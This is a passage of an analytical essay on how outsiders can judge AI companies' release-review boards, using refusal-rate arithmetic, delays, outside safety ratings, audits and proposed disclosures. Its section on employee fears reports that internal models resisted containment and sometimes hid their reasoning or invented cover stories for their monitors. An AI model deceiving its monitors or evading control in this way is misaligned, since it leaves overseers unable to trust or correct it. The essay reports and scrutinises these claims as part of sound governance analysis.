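The EU Model Report is probably the best document on the decision. An outsider could request a copy from the Commission under EU rules on access to documents, but the exceptions for commercial secrets and public security would probably block the request. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge a company's governance because the law makes companies disclose so little.

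For an Anthropic model released in the same month, an outsider could identify both offices that had to approve it and check the company's account against its registration statement. But the RSO's name and any doubts the officer had about the model could remain private.

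## What can an outsider infer from an approval, a delay or silence?

Because reviewers' discussions stay private, outsiders have to judge how closely a deployment review board examines releases mainly from the results. They see many approvals, a few delays and no clear case of a board formally refusing a release. Either thorough or cursory review could produce that record.

### Two readings of the same record

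On the first reading, boards mostly ratify what management wants. Management usually writes the rules, prepares the papers and sets the launch date. By the time a proposal reaches the reviewers, the company has spent months on the model and may have promised it to customers. A reviewer who refuses must justify an obvious loss to the company by pointing to a harm that may never happen, while one who approves rarely has to explain anything. Competition adds to the pressure. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which a panel of experts graded nine AI companies, one panelist complained that developers' frameworks do not require companies to apply them strictly when competitors are less careful. Under these conditions, even diligent and honest reviewers can end up ratifying management's decisions.

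On the second reading, the real review happens before the formal decision. Safety staff test early, product teams learn what reviewers object to, and they fix or drop weak proposals before anyone has to refuse them. Similarly, few doctoral candidates fail their final examination, because a good supervisor doesn't let a bad thesis go forward. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a reasonable example of this early review. After the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) concluded that the model had reached the High threshold, staff documented its safeguards and outsiders tested them by attacking them. If that work was good, there was little reason left to refuse release. When a refusal does happen, the company has ordinary reasons to keep it confidential, as Kolter did when he declined to discuss the record of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

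The two readings differ over what staff would have submitted to a weaker board, which an outsider can't tell from a count of refusals. If they would have submitted a worse model, the board improved the release without refusing anything, but if they would have submitted the same one, it added very little.

### How much silence is worth

Suppose a board refuses 10% of proposals and 20% of its refusals become public (both numbers are invented). Each proposal then has a 2% chance of producing a publicly known refusal, so the chance of seeing none in 20 proposals is 0.98^20, or about 67%. For a board that never refuses, the chance is 100%.

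An outsider can infer little from silence when few refusals become public. Someone might start out thinking a board equally likely to never refuse a proposal or to refuse 10% of them. If only a fifth of refusals become public, seeing none after 20 proposals should leave that person only about 60% confident that the board never refuses. If every refusal were public, a board that refuses 10% of proposals would have about a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) of showing none, and the same person should be about 89% confident. With only a fifth of refusals public, reaching that confidence would take more than 100 proposals without a public refusal.

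The calculation unrealistically assumes that proposals are independent, both in whether the board refuses them and in whether a refusal becomes public. Successive models often share a base model and its faults, so refusals would probably cluster. Leaks probably would too, because the same confidentiality rules cover all of a company's decisions. If there is a 20% chance that a company leaks every refusal and an 80% chance that it leaks none, the average chance that a refusal becomes public is the same as before, but the chance of silence rises from 67% to about 82%.

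Outsiders also don't know how many proposals a board received. They can count releases, but that count leaves out proposals that staff withdrew after a difficult meeting. The example also measures only how often a board refuses proposals, not how closely it examines them. A careless board could refuse one proposal in ten for bad reasons, and a very careful one could refuse none because it gets problems fixed before approving.

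An outsider could learn much more from one confirmed refusal than from years of silence, because it would rule out the possibility that the board never refuses. The closest example is OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but the public accounts don't identify who made it.

### Why a delay is also ambiguous

A visible delay may have nothing to do with a review board, although it seems like better evidence of scrutiny than an approval or silence. The US government caused some of the most prominent delays in 2026. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. The delay is not evidence that OpenAI's own reviewers had doubts, though they may have.

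The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of their cyberattack capabilities. This interrupted Fable 5's public release after only a few days. Anthropic's reviewers had presumably approved that release, so an outsider who credited them with the interruption would be wrong.

Management can also delay a model without a reviewer objecting. For example, Anthropic postponed its next training run partly to improve security. A company with poor protection against theft might sensibly wait even if its reviewers thought the model itself was safe.

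Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive for delay. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings about its models as marketing. Anthropic had called Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, then released Fable, a version with safeguards, two months later. That timing is consistent with marketing, but also with a sincere warning followed by two months of work on the safeguards.

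Anthropic benefits from a reputation for caution. Shortly before the company's stock market listing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety joined a statement attacking what it saw as a disconnect between Anthropic's "safety" branding and its attempt to build self-improving AI (*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). If customers and investors value that reputation, Anthropic may recover some of the cost of a well-publicised delay.

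Amodei has listed the delay of Mythos among decisions that helped safety and cost Anthropic commercially. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions were costly and did not think they were schemes, but he thought other legitimate considerations had forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see. Similar caution seems fair for delays in general. A costly delay is decent evidence that somebody took a problem seriously, but weak evidence that a review board found it. An unannounced delay that later came out in internal records would be more convincing, because the company could not have done it for publicity.

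### What employees fear

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

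Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

This evidence can support both readings. If problems come up early, one would expect staff to argue openly long before a release. But employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These employees evidently did not expect formal review to be enough protection.

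However, they were describing a fear about future decisions. Mills does not report any case where a board approved a model against its own judgement or management overruled a board. More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, but they were anonymous, and it is hard to tell how many colleagues share their view or whether any of the sources had taken part in a release review.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, citing the training delay. Anthropic's point about internal models is a good one, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. In the replies Mills quotes or summarises, neither company explained who would decide to hold a model back.

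The debate also makes silence harder to interpret. If a company keeps its most dangerous models for internal use, a board that reviews only releases may never receive them. Its record would then show no refusals, just like the record of a board that had only safe models to review.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that he said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Giving up his job makes his concern credible, but it is a judgement about the companies' priorities and doesn't show how either one reviewed a particular model.

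### What outside ratings measure

Independent ratings are useful for comparing companies' rules, but much less useful for judging how closely reviewers follow them. For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, gave seven experts evidence on 37 indicators and asked them to grade companies from A to F. It did not grade Microsoft. Its results for the other companies discussed here were as follows.

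| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Reviewers' main concern about who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | It weakened its pledge to pause |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | Leadership can override SAG |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | Unclear who can halt a release independently of executives |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | No stated board power over releases |
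| xAI | F | D | F | No defined decision-maker or oversight body |

Neither of the two narrower grades measures release review alone. "Safety frameworks" also covers how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks. Of the four indicators under "governance and accountability", three concern whistleblowing and one concerns company structure. Anthropic's B in that category is therefore evidence of good structure and good handling of whistleblowing, but little evidence of how carefully anyone reads a Risk Report.

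The institute also acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, assumes that official reports are truthful, and finds it hard to distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and not all of them graded every area. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so it predates xAI's current framework and OpenAI's decisions about the GPT-6 models. The panel also includes the founder of Encode, a policy group that employs Nathan Calvin and has been in open conflict with OpenAI.

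Older scores from the Future of Life Institute (2025) are more specific, and they show that ratings based on documents can mislead. xAI scored 40% on decision-making, ahead of OpenAI at 28%, largely because it had named owners for its main risks and described how it would escalate incidents. But it scored only 10% on having a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead, and former employees later said that little or no safety review remained at the company.

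The same scores included a criterion for a management risk committee that meets regularly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all received 0%, and Meta received 25%. Outsiders therefore had little basis for assuming that managers at these companies met regularly to discuss risk, though the scores don't prove that they never did so.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve developers. A company that copied every leading practice from its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. The assessors thought the frameworks' vague commitments made it difficult to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its promises.

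#### Separate reviewers and internal audit

These ratings draw on a common idea in risk management, that different people should make a decision, challenge it, audit the process and oversee the whole. The Future of Life Institute explains that several layers of review prevent a single point of failure, and that independent oversight matters most when safety conflicts with commercial pressure. The EU's code of practice divides responsibilities in a similar way, and suggests that a head of internal audit provide assurance to the board.

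Internal audit is probably the most useful of these for judging how closely approvers examined a release. For a past release, an auditor could compare what staff knew with what the approvers received, without deciding whether the model was safe. Auditors could also check whether the safeguards described in the papers were running. At Anthropic, such a check might have exposed the missing classifiers on contractor platforms months earlier.

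The index found no internal or external audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI's framework provides for independent audits of its security controls, a narrower task. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its own procedures. Outside audits may soon become more common. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. It also reports that the White House's SI Force, a body dealing with advanced AI, has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. If an auditor checks only that a meeting took place, outsiders will learn little about how thorough the review was.

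### Disclosures that would separate the readings

Companies could settle much of this by publishing a short record of each decision.

| Disclosure | If the board mostly ratifies | If reviewers get problems fixed early |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting dates | One meeting, after management has fixed the launch date | Several meetings, starting while changes are still possible |
| Papers seen | A summary from management | Full test reports, with staff criticism and earlier drafts |
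| Questions asked | Few, with no effect on the evidence | Some lead to new tests or corrections |
| Conditions imposed | Only those management had already proposed | Limits or safeguards missing from the first proposal |
| Dissents | None, even when staff disagree strongly | Occasional, with a written answer |

No single item in a board's published record would be conclusive. A board can meet six times and learn nothing, and members who expect publication may ask questions for show. A unanimous vote can also be sincere when the evidence is good. The conditions attached to an approval are probably the most informative, especially if the company publishes the first proposal alongside the approved version so that readers can see whether the review changed anything.

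Much of this material should already exist. Companies that follow the EU code have to record their main risk decisions and the reasons for their safety practices, keep those records for at least ten years and give them to the AI Office on request. Companies could reasonably redact some details and wait several months before publishing a dissent.

A company could keep all of its board's discussions private and still publish each year how many proposals the board received, changed, sent back and refused. Outsiders could learn much more from a published count of zero refusals than they can from the current silence.
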